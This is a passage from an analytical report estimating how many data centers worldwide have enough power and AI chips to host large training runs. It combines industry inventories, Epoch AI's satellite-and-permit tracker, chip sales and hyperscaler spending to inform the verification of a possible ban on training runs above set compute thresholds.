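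Pilz and Heim used the two colocation counts to estimate the world total. They assumed that 40 percent of data centers are colocation facilities and divided each count by 0.4, which gave 5,500 and 21,250. But 40 percent is roughly colocation's share of the world's hardware. Its share of buildings is probably smaller, because most company-owned data centers are only about a tenth the size of a colocation facility. The true number of small data centers may therefore exceed 30,000. This matters for detecting training runs of 10^24 FLOP, which a site of well under 1 MW can host, but hardly at all for finding sites above 100 MW.

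Adding the directories to the hyperscale count would produce duplicates, because hyperscalers lease about 40 percent of their capacity and many of the buildings they lease also appear in colocation listings. Large colocation campuses are hard to classify even when they appear only once. A 150 MW campus is a candidate site for covert training based on power alone, but if ten tenants each control a tenth of the servers, none of them could use the whole site for a training run without the others' cooperation.

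### The GPU clusters database

Epoch AI's database is closer to the count a monitor needs, because every cluster it lists contains AI chips. Its compilers searched public reports for clusters built since 2019. *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, the paper that introduced the database, estimates that the listed clusters contained 10 to 20 percent of the world's AI supercomputing capacity in March 2025.

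This coverage refers to computing capacity, so dividing the 500 entries by it, which gives 2,500 to 5,000, does not reliably estimate the number of such clusters in the world. That range may be too low, because a company is more likely to announce its largest cluster than its tenth largest, and the list may therefore include a smaller share of clusters than of capacity. It could also be too high as a count of data centers, because some older clusters may no longer be running and several clusters can stand on one site.

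The minimum size also rises over time, because it depends on the largest cluster in operation. In March 2025, when xAI's Colossus had 200,000 chips, the minimum was about 2,000 comparable chips, or roughly 3 MW. At 40 percent utilization, a cluster of that size would perform about 6 × 10^24 FLOP in 90 days with 16-bit numbers, or about 1.2 × 10^25 with 8-bit ones.

### Which sites are missing

Industry inventories have the largest gaps where owners have no reason to advertise their data centers. Synergy Research Group attributes 32 percent of the world's capacity to data centers that organizations run on their own premises. The firm estimates this share from hardware sales and does not list the sites, so the capacity is known only as a total. Most of these data centers are small, but nobody has published how many exceed 10 MW. On-premises capacity has begun to grow again after years of stagnation,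 partly because companies are buying AI hardware for their own buildings.

Government sites are missing for similar reasons. Some national supercomputers are well documented, such as Italy's Leonardo, which has about 13,000 Nvidia A100 chips and a capacity of about 10 MW. But a military or intelligence data center sells nothing to the public, and its owner may want to conceal its size. The hyperscale count covers 21 companies and the colocation research about 320, and neither would normally include such a site.

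These omissions matter more than their share of capacity suggests. A state that wanted to train a model in secret could choose a building it already keeps off public lists rather than one with hundreds of commercial customers. A list of 90 percent of the world's large data centers could therefore include far less than 90 percent of those used for covert training.

China is the largest gap by country. Pilz and Heim caution that their sources focus on the United States and Europe, and their figure for China is a guess. Other data place it within a plausible range:

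- The growth that the IEA projects for each country implies that Chinese data centers used about 103 terawatt-hours in 2024, or 56 percent as much as American ones.
- IDCA gives 8.5 GW for China and 29.2 GW for the United States, a ratio of 29 percent. Its Chinese figure is lower than the 12 GW that the IEA's data imply for two years earlier.
- Synergy Research Group put the United States at 54 percent of hyperscale capacity at the end of 2024 and China at about a third of the rest, a ratio of 28 percent.

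These ratios would give China between 19 and 37 sites if applied to the 67 large American sites of 2023, compared with the about 33 that Pilz and Heim assumed. An error of that size would change the world total by only about a tenth.

Chinese sites are much harder to locate than their number is to estimate. In July 2026, Epoch AI's satellite-based tracker contained more than 60 sites, only three of them Chinese (Liang, 2026, *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*). China had registered 42 clusters with more than 10,000 AI chips each by early 2026. Several of these clusters may share a site, and some may be too small for the tracker, but three sites are unlikely to account for all 42.

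## How many AI sites have been found with satellites and permits?

Another way to count AI data centers is to locate them on satellite images and estimate each one's power from the equipment outside. Epoch AI's public tracker, which is compiled this way, listed 99 sites with a total of 15.7 GW of IT power in late November 2026. Some are still under construction. Probably about 80 are operating, of which about 50 have more than 100 MW of IT power and two have more than 1 GW. They hold perhaps half of the world's AI computing capacity, so these counts are minimums for the number of candidates.

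### Finding a site

Epoch AI's researchers usually begin with news reports, company announcements, social media and commercial databases, and they also had their own list of GPU clusters to start from. After reading that Amazon had data centers in Madison County, Mississippi, they looked through satellite images of the area and found a large patch of freshly cleared land. The buildings nearby had the same design as an Amazon data center they already knew in Indiana. While looking for part of Meta's Prometheus site in New Albany, Ohio, they also came across sites belonging to Amazon and Microsoft.

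According to Epoch AI, three features together distinguish a modern AI data center from a warehouse or factory. Cooling units, which are boxes with fans on top, stand around the building or on its roof. Backup generators form rows of long boxes beside it. A substation connects the site to the grid. It usually sits on an open gray slab in the United States but is often inside a building in China. The Federation of American Scientists says a building of similar size surrounded only by trucks and loading areas is probably a warehouse.

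Free images from the European Sentinel-2 satellites are sharp enough to show land clearing. Counting a data center's cooling fans requires pixels of 30 centimeters or less, so Epoch AI buys images from commercial providers.

Permits supply details that satellite images lack. American data centers normally need an air quality permit for their diesel generators, and the application may list the generators, the planned buildings and the owner. Generator capacity often matches the site's peak power, but the largest AI data centers increasingly have much less generator capacity than that. Rules for publishing permits vary between local governments and even more between countries, which probably helps explain why most of the sites on the list are American.

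Satellite images and permits work best for finding data centers whose owners are not hiding them. The Federation of American Scientists considers satellite images poorly suited to finding data centers from scratch, and Epoch AI expects to miss sites that no news report or database mentions. An owner who announces nothing and files no public permits would leave researchers without most of their usual leads.

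### From fans to megawatts

Nearly all the electricity that computers use turns into heat, so a building's cooling capacity indicates how much power its computers can draw. Epoch AI collected the specifications of hundreds of cooling products and fitted a model that predicts a unit's capacity from its type, its floor space, and the number and diameter of its fans. Two formulas then give the power:

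IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units / cooling overhead

facility power = IT power × peak PUE

The cooling overhead allows for heat from other sources, such as power supplies and lighting. Peak power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the ratio of a site's total power capacity to its IT power. Epoch AI assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for hyperscalers and 1.4 for other operators unless it has better information.

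One building at Google's site in Omaha, Nebraska, has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across. The model gives about 30 MW of cooling per tower, or 210.5 MW for the building. A permit lists a capacity of 144,480 gallons of water per minute. The industry usually assumes that 3 gallons per minute carry away 4,396 watts of heat, which puts the permitted capacity at 211.7 MW, less than 1 percent above the model's figure. The cooling overhead must lie between 1 and the peak PUE of 1.2, so the building has between 175 and 210 MW of IT power.

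Some buildings, such as Amazon's standard data centers, do not fit the model because they have no obvious fans outside. A single one can still hold tens of thousands of the company's Trainium chips. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as chips get hotter.

### From megawatts to chips

Pilz and Heim argued in late 2024 that satellite images are of limited use for tracking computing power because they do not show the chips. The Federation of American Scientists, which reports their view, considers broad estimates of capacity possible.

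Epoch AI sometimes learns which chips a site uses from the owner's statements. Otherwise it infers them from its estimates of which company owns which chips, assuming that a chip goes into use about three months after its sale. For example, it would assume a mix of two recent TPU models for a Google site that opened in early 2026, and Nvidia's B200 for a Microsoft site operating by mid-2025. It then divides the site's IT power by the power needed per chip to get the number of chips.

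Estimates of computing capacity are therefore less stable than estimates of power. Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* (2026) records that on November 6 the estimate for Huawei's site in Wuhu, China, fell from 97,000 to 53,000 H100e, while its estimated power changed only from 199 to 197 MW. Epoch AI had replaced a single assumed chip type with a mix that included Nvidia's much slower H20. The revision would move the site below a threshold of 80,000 H100e but leave it on the same side of almost any threshold in megawatts.

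### Telling whether a site is running

A finished building may still be empty or waiting for power, so researchers also look for signs of operation. In December 2025, Epoch AI noticed snow in the fan openings of some chillers at Alibaba's Zhangbei site in China. Warm air from a running chiller would have melted it, so those units were probably off. At Huawei's Horinger site in Inner Mongolia, spinning fans left colored streaks in satellite images. At Lake Mariner in New York, the developer expected to finish a building in March 2026, but a drone video on May 8 showed that its cooling fans were not spinning.

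Announcements can be wrong about dates by months. The Federation of American Scientists compared images of a data center in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, planned to have 20 halls of 5 MW each, with statements by its builder, Khazna. On April 21, 2025, Khazna announced that the steel structures were complete. An image from April 3 shows that parts of the foundation were still missing, and the steel framework was only nearing completion in August. Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures", but it also moved its opening date from the third quarter of 2025 to December 2026 for a first phase.

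xAI had a permit for 15 temporary gas turbines at its Colossus 1 site in Memphis, but photographs taken from an airplane in April 2025 showed 35. After public complaints, the company began to remove the extra ones. A satellite image from October shows 12 turbines, fewer than the 15 permanent ones allowed by then.

The Federation also used the Memphis images to estimate power. It assumed that a new substation could supply about 150 MW because the substation was roughly as large as another whose capacity the local utility had published. The utility's statement gave the same figure. But an image of a substation only helps estimate what a site could draw from the grid, and a site with its own turbines can use more power than that.

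### How large are the errors?

A cooling unit can run at different settings, and manufacturers' specifications suggest that its true capacity could be half or twice the model's estimate. Epoch AI has found smaller errors in practice. Its estimates were almost exact in the two cases where it obtained the actual cooling capacity. Where it had another reference value, such as IT power calculated from a known number of chips, the model's estimates were between 77 and 118 percent of that value. These comparisons are not a fully independent test, because Epoch AI had adjusted the model partly to fit them. Epoch AI's usual margin of error, a factor of 1.4, is wider than these comparisons alone would suggest.

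Combining sources reduces the error in power estimates. For the Abilene site in Texas, Epoch AI compared six estimates, which ranged from 139 to 190 MW of facility power per building, and settled on 147 MW. For Colossus 1, estimates based on cooling equipment alone had a much wider range, about 200 to 500 MW, according to the Federation of American Scientists. The published figure was 300 MW.

Mistaking one kind of equipment for another can cause much larger errors. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, Epoch AI first mistook air-cooled condensers for evaporative towers, and its model gave a power estimate of 1.5 GW, which was implausible for a building of that size. In mid-2026, Epoch AI listed the site at about 450,000 H100e. At the same power per H100e as Microsoft's similar site in Atlanta, that would use about 370 MW, a quarter of the first estimate.

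A site's cooling equipment can also exceed what its known chips need. A building in Melbourne has 53 large chillers, more than enough for the 18,400 Nvidia processors its operator has announced. Epoch AI lists only the 41 MW those processors require, so the site's real capacity may be higher.

### How many sites are above each size?

The table below counts operating sites by IT power in late November 2026. The minimums and the countries cover only sites whose size is known from Epoch AI's figures. The best estimates also allow for the other sites on the list.

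| IT power above | Minimum | United States | China | Malaysia | Elsewhere | Best estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 MW | 57 | 47 | 5 | 1 | 4 | about 80 |
| 100 MW | 34 | 28 | 5 | 1 | 0 | about 50 |
| 300 MW | 9 | 8 | 0 | 1 | 0 | about 11 |
| 1 GW | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

The two sites above 1 GW are Colossus 2 and Amazon's New Carlisle site. The Malaysian site is DayOne Nusajaya in Johor Bahru, with 473 MW. The four sites elsewhere are in Australia, Indonesia, Norway and Portugal.

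Epoch AI has published power figures for 28 of the 57 operating sites. For the other 29, its June 2026 list gives computing capacity, including increases scheduled for that summer. Dividing this capacity by 1,400 H100e per MW gives each site's minimum power. That ratio comes from Anthropic's part of Lake Mariner, whose new Google TPUs are the most efficient chips at any site with published figures. Five of the 34 sites above 100 MW were due to reach their listed capacity between June and August, and some could be late. Meta's Prometheus site, for example, was scheduled to have about 1 million H100e by October but had only 770,000 in late November.

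The best estimate for 100 MW includes two further groups. One is seven Google sites that each have between 47,000 and 130,000 H100e, so they must draw at least 34 to 93 MW each. But Google's site in Papillion, Nebraska, which has older TPUs, needs 237 MW for about 101,000 H100e. At that ratio, all seven would exceed 100 MW, so most of them probably do.

The second group is 29 sites for which neither figure is available, and they account for the remaining 3 GW or so. If about three-quarters of them are operating, as on the June list, the operating sites average about 135 MW each, and perhaps a dozen exceed 100 MW. If all 36 sites in the two groups were above 100 MW, the count would be 70. The last 13 of the 99 sites come from the June list and were probably still unfinished.

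The 10 MW row is incomplete for a different reason. According to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), the tracker mainly covers sites that will have at least 100 MW of IT power when finished, with a lower threshold outside the United States. It generally leaves out data centers that opened before 2024. A search for sites of 10 to 100 MW would therefore need a different list.

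Some sites are so close to a threshold that an ordinary error could put them on the wrong side. Among the 28 sites with published power, seven are within a factor of 1.4 of 100 MW:

- Three are listed above it: Meta Aiken (129 MW), Meta Los Lunas (118 MW) and Envision's site in Ulanqab, China (118 MW).
- Four are listed below it: Meta Gallatin (87 MW), Meta Sarpy (80 MW), Microsoft SAT40 (75 MW) and Oracle Batam (72 MW).

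Three of the 28 are equally close to 300 MW and three to 1 GW, but none is that close to 10 MW.

These errors matter more for any single site than for the count. If the seven estimates are independently wrong by the usual amount, on average about three of the sites would still be above 100 MW, give or take one. An error common to all seven would not cancel out. For example, if the cooling model overstated every site by 20 percent, Los Lunas and Ulanqab would both drop below 100 MW.

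Gallatin would already count as a large data center in Pilz and Heim's estimate, because its facility power is about 104 MW.

The count can also change within weeks. Earlier in November, Epoch AI listed 96 sites totaling 15.1 GW, and only New Carlisle was above 1 GW. Colossus 2 and Prometheus, both already on the list, account for most of the 0.6 GW added since then.

### What share of the world's AI capacity is on the list?

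Epoch AI put its coverage at 46 percent on December 3, 2026, with a 90 percent interval from 30 to 79 percent. The calculation is a single division:

coverage = computing capacity of the listed sites / computing capacity of all AI chips in use

Both numbers are estimates. The listed capacity depends on each site's power and on assumptions about its chips. The world total comes from Epoch AI's database of chip sales, which The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) describes as based on financial reports and analysts' estimates. Some of the chips sold are not yet in use, and nobody outside the companies knows exactly how many.

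The interval's width must come mainly from uncertainty in the world total and from errors that affect many sites at once, such as a wrong assumption about which chips a large company installed in a given year. Independent errors at individual sites would mostly cancel, leaving the list's total power probably within 10 percent of the truth. Epoch AI tries to avoid one error that could affect many sites by not using its figures for xAI's chips to work out which chips xAI's data centers contain, because those figures come from its own analysis of the same data centers.

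The interval implies that for every H100e at the listed sites, the world has between 0.3 and 2.3 H100e elsewhere, with a best estimate of 1.2. As with the GPU clusters database, this ratio does not give the number of missing sites.

404 Media reported coverage of about 15 percent in November 2025, when the tracker was new and had just over a dozen sites. Coverage reached 44 percent with 86 sites in September 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. The 13 sites added since then have raised coverage by only about two percentage points because the world total has also grown.

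### Chinese sites

The list still had only three Chinese sites in September. Globaia's *The Build-out* attributes the low count to the limits of open sources rather than to where companies build. By early November the list had at least five operating Chinese sites.

Epoch AI studied one of the five in detail. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, combined satellite images with public documents about Huawei's Horinger campus in Inner Mongolia. They estimated its AI computing capacity at about 7 percent of Colossus 2's. By the end of November, growth at Colossus 2 had reduced that share to about 5.5 percent.

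The Huawei Horinger campus has three zones. Only the western and southern ones have enough cooling for AI work, so counting every building as an AI data center would overestimate the campus's AI capacity. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) dates each AI building by its fans, water vapor and parked cars. The first began operating in June 2025 with 42 MW, the second brought the total to 87 MW in May 2026, and the third brought it to 170 MW in August. A fourth should raise it to 216 MW in late December.

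The number of chips is harder to determine than the power. For each building, Epoch AI multiplied the reported number of AI processors it can hold by about 76 percent, the reported share of server racks in use in the area. This gave an estimate of 81,000 H100e, down from 89,000 before the study. Huawei's documents describe servers designed mainly for training and running large models, but they don't show what those servers are computing.

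| Site | IT power (MW) | H100e |
|---|---|---|
| VNET Bayin Ulanqab | 221 | 123,000 |
| Huawei Wuhu | 197 | 53,000 |
| Huawei Horinger | 170 | 81,000 |
| Alibaba Zhangbei | 169 | 32,000 |
| Envision Galaxy Ulanqab | 118 | 48,000 |

All five Chinese sites exceed 100 MW, but together they have only about a third of Abilene's computing capacity. None has the 160,000 H100e needed for 10^27 FLOP in 90 days, so a monitor who used that threshold instead of 100 MW would have no Chinese candidates on this list. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* (2026) projects that site to reach 700 MW and 388,000 H100e in the third quarter of 2027, which is above both thresholds. Epoch AI thinks ByteDance may own the site's chips, but labels this as speculative.

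The announcement and outside observation also differ for the Envision site. Global Times' *Envision, DeepSeek's Ulanqab pivot taps China's energy strengths, natl plan* (2026) reported that the campus had entered operation on August 6, with a planned capacity of 2 GW. Epoch AI dates the start to November 1, with an initial capacity of 118 MW, about 6 percent of the plan. A list compiled from announcements could have counted it among the world's gigawatt sites nearly three months before it had any confirmed capacity.

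### SemiAnalysis's larger list

The research firm SemiAnalysis tracks far more buildings but sells its data to companies, so outsiders cannot check its count. Data Center Richness' *Data Centers 2026* (2026) reports that SemiAnalysis's model covers 5,000 facilities worldwide. The firm uses property records, permits, power data, freedom-of-information documents, and software that analyzes frequent satellite images. Not all 5,000 are AI data centers, so the figure is more comparable to the industry inventories than to Epoch AI's 99.

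The two organizations also disagree about the largest sites. In a public ranking from early 2026, SemiAnalysis put two groups of Google campuses at the top, one around Omaha and one around Columbus, Ohio, and ranked New Carlisle fourth. Epoch AI, which then listed 17 sites, expected New Carlisle to be the first to reach 1 GW. Much of the difference arises because SemiAnalysis combines campuses connected by a fast network, while Epoch AI lists Google's campuses in Omaha, Papillion and Council Bluffs separately.

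SemiAnalysis also estimated that the Columbus group had more than 1 GW of computing capacity in total, but only about 500 MW for AI. A search based on power alone would include the non-AI capacity too.

The two lists are not entirely independent. For a 50 MW site in Vineland, New Jersey, Epoch AI relied partly on SemiAnalysis's satellite work, which showed that half the chillers were still missing in mid-December 2025. If the lists agree on when that site opened, that is weaker evidence than two separate observations would be.

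## How many sites could the chips and money spent so far fill?

Any list of sites leaves out those that nobody has found. The world's total stock of AI chips gives a limit that needs no list, because chips in one site can't also fill another. The chips sold by the end of September 2026 had a combined capacity of about 40 million H100e, enough for at most 400 sites with 100,000 H100e each. The calculation is a single division:

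maximum number of sites of size S or larger = total capacity / S

The limit holds however the chips are distributed, because a site larger than S uses up chips that could have helped fill another site. It also covers secret sites, as long as the sales figures include their chips. Capital spending can be used instead of chip sales, but the result is less reliable.

### The world's stock of AI chips

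Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* estimates how many chips the largest makers have delivered since 2022. Most of these companies do not publish exact sales, so Epoch AI works backwards from money. For Nvidia, the largest seller, it uses this formula:

chips of one type = revenue from AI computing hardware × that type's share of revenue / average price

Nvidia reports its revenue every quarter, and its comments to investors indicate roughly how that revenue divides among chip types. Prices come from media reports and analysts. Epoch AI assumes that Nvidia's GB200 systems cost $33,000 to $42,000 per chip, so each billion dollars of GB200 revenue corresponds to 24,000 to 30,000 chips.

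The evidence for other makers varies. Google buys its TPUs through the chip company Broadcom, so Epoch AI estimates Google's spending from Broadcom's results. It estimates the price per chip from production costs and Broadcom's profit margin. Amazon has disclosed a sales volume for its Trainium2 chip. The figures for Huawei come directly from outside analysts.

In January 2026, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the total at more than 15 million H100 equivalents (H100e). Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) gave about 20 million for all chips sold by the end of 2025, including about 4 million sold in the last quarter.

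Two growth rates can bring this figure up to date. According to Epoch AI, the capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold per year since 2024. Starting from 4 million H100e a quarter, that adds about 19 million in the first three quarters of 2026, for a total of 39 million. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* also reports that total capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year. If that year ended in September 2026, the total grew from the 16 million H100e sold by September 2025 to 42 million.

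If chips go into use three to six months after their sale, between 29 and 37 million H100e are running in early December 2026. This estimate is consistent with the satellite-based tracker. If the tracker's 99 sites hold 46 percent of that total, they would have 13 to 17 million H100e, or 850 to 1,080 per MW of IT power, a range between the ratios for New Carlisle and Colossus 2.

### How wrong could the total be?

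Most of the 90 percent intervals in the chip sales database extend about 1.5-fold in either direction. Applying that factor to 40 million gives a range of 27 to 60 million H100e. Errors for different makers should partly cancel, which would narrow the range, but the extrapolation from 2025 adds some uncertainty.

The best check on Epoch AI's model comes from Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. He disclosed that by October 2025 Nvidia had shipped 4 million Hopper-generation chips, which include the H100, and 3 million of the newer Blackwell generation, both excluding China. The model gave 4.3 million for Hopper and 2.54 million for Blackwell. The Blackwell estimate was about 15 percent too low, well within the usual interval.

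Estimates for other makers have changed more. Epoch AI's *Changelog* records that the estimate for Trainium2 fell from about 2.5 million chips to 1.4 million in March 2026, after Epoch AI began using Amazon's disclosure. In January, Epoch AI had raised its estimate of total TPU capacity by 36 percent, but its estimate of the number of chips by only 5 percent, because it changed its assumptions about which TPU models Google was buying.

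The database does not subtract retired chips, but this matters little so far. Epoch AI's quarterly estimates for 2022 and 2023 add up to about 1.6 million H100e, so the total would be only 4 percent lower even if all those chips had been scrapped. Chips smuggled into China do not distort the total either, because Nvidia's revenue includes their sale.

The database also leaves out some chipmakers, such as Cerebras, Groq and Intel. Epoch AI does not expect them to change the total meaningfully, but they could still matter in a search for one small covert site, which might use their chips.

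### From chips to gigawatts

All the chips sold through 2025 have a combined rated power of 12 GW, which is roughly the most they can draw continuously. Epoch AI multiplies this by 2.5 to account for servers, networking, cooling and other infrastructure, and estimates that the chips need about 30 GW of facility power. Multiplying the 12 GW by 1.74 instead, to account for servers and other IT equipment, gives about 21 GW of IT power.

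The Decoder reported in January that the world's AI chips required more than 10 GW, which is close to the rated power of the chips alone. Dividing 10 GW by 100 MW per site gives a maximum of 100 sites, about half the actual limit.

The roughly 20 million H100e sold since the end of 2025 come mostly from newer, more efficient chips. If these are as efficient as the chips in Colossus 2, they need about 17 GW of IT power. The whole stock would then need about 38 GW, enough for at most 380 sites with 100 MW each. This is close to the limit of 400 sites with 100,000 H100e each, because the stock now averages about 1,050 H100e per MW.

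### The ceiling at different sizes

The table below divides 40 million H100e by several site sizes. Training runs assume 90 days at 40 percent utilization, as before.

| Smallest site (H100e) | Largest run in 90 days (FLOP) | Maximum number of sites | With 27 to 60 million H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| 160 | 10^24 | 250,000 | 170,000 to 375,000 |
| 1,600 | 10^25 | 25,000 | 17,000 to 38,000 |
| 100,000 | 6 × 10^26 | 400 | 270 to 600 |
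| 160,000 | 10^27 | 250 | 170 to 375 |
| 1,000,000 | 6 × 10^27 | 40 | 27 to 60 |

The ceiling is useful for an agreement that bans training runs above 10^27 FLOP, because fewer than a thousand sites could each have enough chips to complete such a run in 90 days. It rules out almost nothing for a ban at 10^24 or 10^25 FLOP, since the world has fewer than 250,000 data centers that anyone would suspect of frontier training.

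The actual number of large sites can be far below the maximum that the chips could fill. The world's chips could fill 40 sites of a million H100e each, but only two sites with published figures, Colossus 2 and Abilene, have more than a million. In Epoch AI's June data, sites with chips installed ranged from about 32,000 H100e to several hundred thousand. The world total would be the same if all the chips were in 4,000 sites of 10,000 H100e each.

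The five largest known sites (Colossus 2, Abilene, New Carlisle, Prometheus and Fairwater Atlanta) have about 4.85 million H100e, enough to fill 48 sites of 100,000 H100e each. Because those chips are in only five sites, the maximum number of sites falls from 400 to about 356.

The same reasoning limits how many sites the tracker can have missed. If 54 percent of the 29 to 37 million H100e in use is at unlisted sites, that compute could fill at most 160 to 200 sites of 100,000 H100e each. The limit depends heavily on the tracker's coverage. If the listed sites hold 15 million H100e, it ranges from 350 unlisted sites of that size at 30 percent coverage to 40 at 79 percent, the two ends of the 90 percent interval.

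Chip totals can also give an upper limit on the number of sites in a single country, which is useful if a monitor already suspects that country. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, 72 percent of AI computing capacity since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including chips that China makes itself. Ten percent of 40 million H100e is 4 million, enough for at most 40 Chinese sites with 100,000 H100e each. If those 4 million H100e needed as much power per H100e as Huawei's Horinger campus, they would need about 8 GW of IT power and could fill more than 80 sites of 100 MW.

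The five Chinese sites on the tracker's list have 337,000 H100e, or about 8 percent of that amount. The tracker's coverage of China is therefore much lower than its worldwide coverage of 46 percent. The Chinese total is uncertain because it relies on customs records, which smugglers try to avoid.

A full site may not be available for one large training run. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used fewer than 4 million of the roughly 16 million H100e running at the end of 2025. Much of the rest served cloud customers, recommended posts and advertisements, or ran smaller developers' models. Google says about half of its computing capacity for machine learning goes to its cloud business.

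### From dollars to gigawatts

Epoch AI estimates that an AI data center requires $38 billion of capital spending (capex) per GW of IT power, of which $26 billion pays for servers and networks and $12 billion for land, buildings and utility works. The cost per GW of facility power is lower, typically $30 billion. At $38 billion per GW, $380 billion buys 10 GW of IT power, enough for at most 100 sites of 100 MW.

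Epoch AI uses the same cost for every year and every type of chip, because the price of AI chips per watt has hardly changed. But newer chips do more computing per watt, so the same money buys more H100e each year.

One financing deal gives a rough outside check on Epoch AI's cost figures. CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results* reports that Broadcom and two investment firms closed a $35 billion financing round in June for a 1 GW deployment by Anthropic. That amount falls between Epoch AI's cost per GW of facility power and its cost per GW of IT power, although the round may not cover everything the site needs.

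The table below applies the $38 billion to the five largest hyperscalers, using Epoch AI's rounded figures for their 2025 spending. Oracle's figure covers the four quarters through November 2025. Amazon spent more than the others, so its row uses Microsoft's amount as a minimum.

| Company | Capital spending in 2025 | IT power (GW) | Sites of 100 MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | over $110 billion | over 2.9 | over 29 |
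| Microsoft | about $110 billion | 2.9 | 29 |
| Alphabet (Google) | about $90 billion | 2.4 | 24 |
| Meta | $72 billion | 1.9 | 19 |
| Oracle | about $35 billion | 0.9 | 9 |
| Total | over $417 billion | over 11 | over 110 |

Every $10 billion that Amazon spent above the minimum raises the ceiling by fewer than three sites.

In May, Epoch AI wrote that hyperscalers' capital spending was growing by about 70 percent a year and that the companies expected similar growth in 2026. That would bring the five companies' spending that year to more than $700 billion, enough for about 19 GW, or 190 sites. Epoch AI's starting estimate for AI spending by all companies in 2027 is perhaps $1 trillion, though it sees no guarantee that rapid growth will continue.

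### Where the conversion from money fails

The most obvious problem is that the five companies also buy things other than AI data centers. A large minority of Amazon's spending goes to warehouses and other retail infrastructure. None of the five reports how much of its capital spending is for AI.

Purchases from Nvidia provide a check on the table's figures for Microsoft and Meta, because both companies rely mainly on Nvidia's AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that Meta accounted for about 13 percent of Nvidia's data center revenue in 2025 and Microsoft for 21 percent. That revenue was around $200 billion, so Meta spent about $26 billion and Microsoft about $42 billion. Computing equipment costs $26 billion per GW. If all of that went to Nvidia, these purchases would equip 1 GW for Meta and 1.6 GW for Microsoft, little more than half the amounts in the table. The true capacities are probably higher,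 because other suppliers receive part of the computing budget.

Spending and the capacity it buys also often fall in different years. A company pays for land, buildings and electrical equipment long before it installs chips, and it may pay suppliers in advance to secure scarce parts. During rapid growth, much of a year's spending therefore goes to sites that will open later. Adding up several years reduces this error but cannot remove it, because the latest year always includes spending on unfinished sites. Loans have the opposite effect, since a site can run for years before its owner finishes paying for it.

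Replacing chips costs money but adds no sites. Fitting new chips into an existing 100 MW building costs about $2.6 billion. Replacement is probably a small part of spending so far, because most AI chips are less than three years old. It will grow as the large numbers of chips bought in 2025 and 2026 age.

All of these errors make the ceiling higher than necessary. Two others can make it too low to be a true maximum.

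Leasing changes how much capacity a company's spending can equip. Oracle says that the "vast majority" of its capital spending is for computing equipment, because it leases its data centers. Its $35 billion therefore equips about 1.3 GW at $26 billion per GW, compared with 0.9 GW at the full cost. The landlord pays for the building and may count the site as its own. At Abilene, for example, Oracle owns the chips, but the developer Crusoe built the data center. A monitor who converted both companies' spending into sites would count part of Abilene twice. If the five companies leased 40 percent of their new AI capacity, their $417 billion would equip 12.6 GW instead of 11.

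Google and Amazon design some of their own chips, which cost them less than Nvidia's. In Epoch AI's data, Google pays about $4,100 for a TPU v6e, which is rated at 380 watts. After allowing for servers and other IT equipment, a gigawatt of IT power supports about 1.5 million of these chips. They cost about $6 billion, compared with roughly $17 billion for a gigawatt of GB200 chips. Google's cost per GW might therefore be closer to $27 billion than to $38 billion, and $90 billion could buy 3.3 GW instead of 2.4.

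For the five companies together, the errors seem to have roughly canceled out in 2025. The world's stock of AI chips tripled that year, an increase of about 13 million H100e. According to Epoch AI, the five owned 71 percent of the stock at the end of the year, up from 63 percent in early 2024. If they also bought 71 percent of the new chips, they added about 9.5 million H100e. At roughly 1,000 H100e per MW, those chips need 9.5 GW, a little less than the 11 GW from the spending figures. This agreement between the totals does not make the figure for any one company reliable.

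### Owners outside the five

The remaining 29 percent of the world's AI computing capacity belongs to companies such as xAI and CoreWeave, Chinese firms, governments, and smaller cloud providers. At the end of 2025, this was about 6 million H100e, enough for at most 58 sites with 100,000 H100e each. If the share is the same now, a world total of 40 million H100e would leave enough for at most 116 such sites. The hyperscalers' capital spending doesn't include any of these sites.

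Developers are also finding new ways to pay for sites. Broadcom arranged financing with the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone that is meant to support more than 20 GW for OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2028. At $38 billion per GW, that capacity would cost over $760 billion, much of which might never appear in the five hyperscalers' accounts. Chip sales would still include the hardware, so they are the better starting point for a worldwide ceiling. Spending is more useful for checking a company's claims about what it is building.

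Both ceilings apply only to sites equipped with chips. A site with 100 MW of IT power but no chips costs about $1.2 billion, less than a third as much as an equipped one. The five companies' 2025 spending could have paid for nearly 350 of these empty sites. A list of candidates based on power alone includes them, so it can be longer than 400 even though the world's chips could not fill every site on it.

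## How many candidates are there at each size?

About 180 sites worldwide probably have at least 100 MW of IT power, and about half of them have that much power for AI chips alone. The table below combines the industry inventories, the satellite-based tracker and the chip totals. Each cell shows a best estimate for early December 2026, with a plausible range in parentheses. The ranges are judgments rather than statistical confidence intervals.

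| IT power above | Sites with enough power | Sites with enough power and AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| 10 MW | about 900 (500 to 2,200) | about 500 (200 to 1,000) |
| 100 MW | about 180 (100 to 400) | about 90 (40 to 150) |
| 1 GW | about 5 (2 to 15) | 2 (1 to 4) |

Only the last cell, two AI sites above 1 GW, is based almost entirely on observation. Its range allows for errors in Epoch AI's power estimates, since New Carlisle is barely above the threshold and Abilene is not far below it. The 90 AI sites above 100 MW consist of about 50 from Epoch AI's tracker and an estimated 40 that the tracker lacks. Most of the 500 above 10 MW are extrapolated. In the first column, the upper two cells are updated from Pilz and Heim's 2023 estimate, and the figure for 1 GW is a guess.

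Pilz and Heim thought in 2023 that only a small fraction of data centers above 10 MW held large AI clusters. The table suggests that about half do now. That is a large change, but chipmakers had sold only about 1.6 million H100e by the end of 2023 and have now sold about 40 million.

### Sites with enough power

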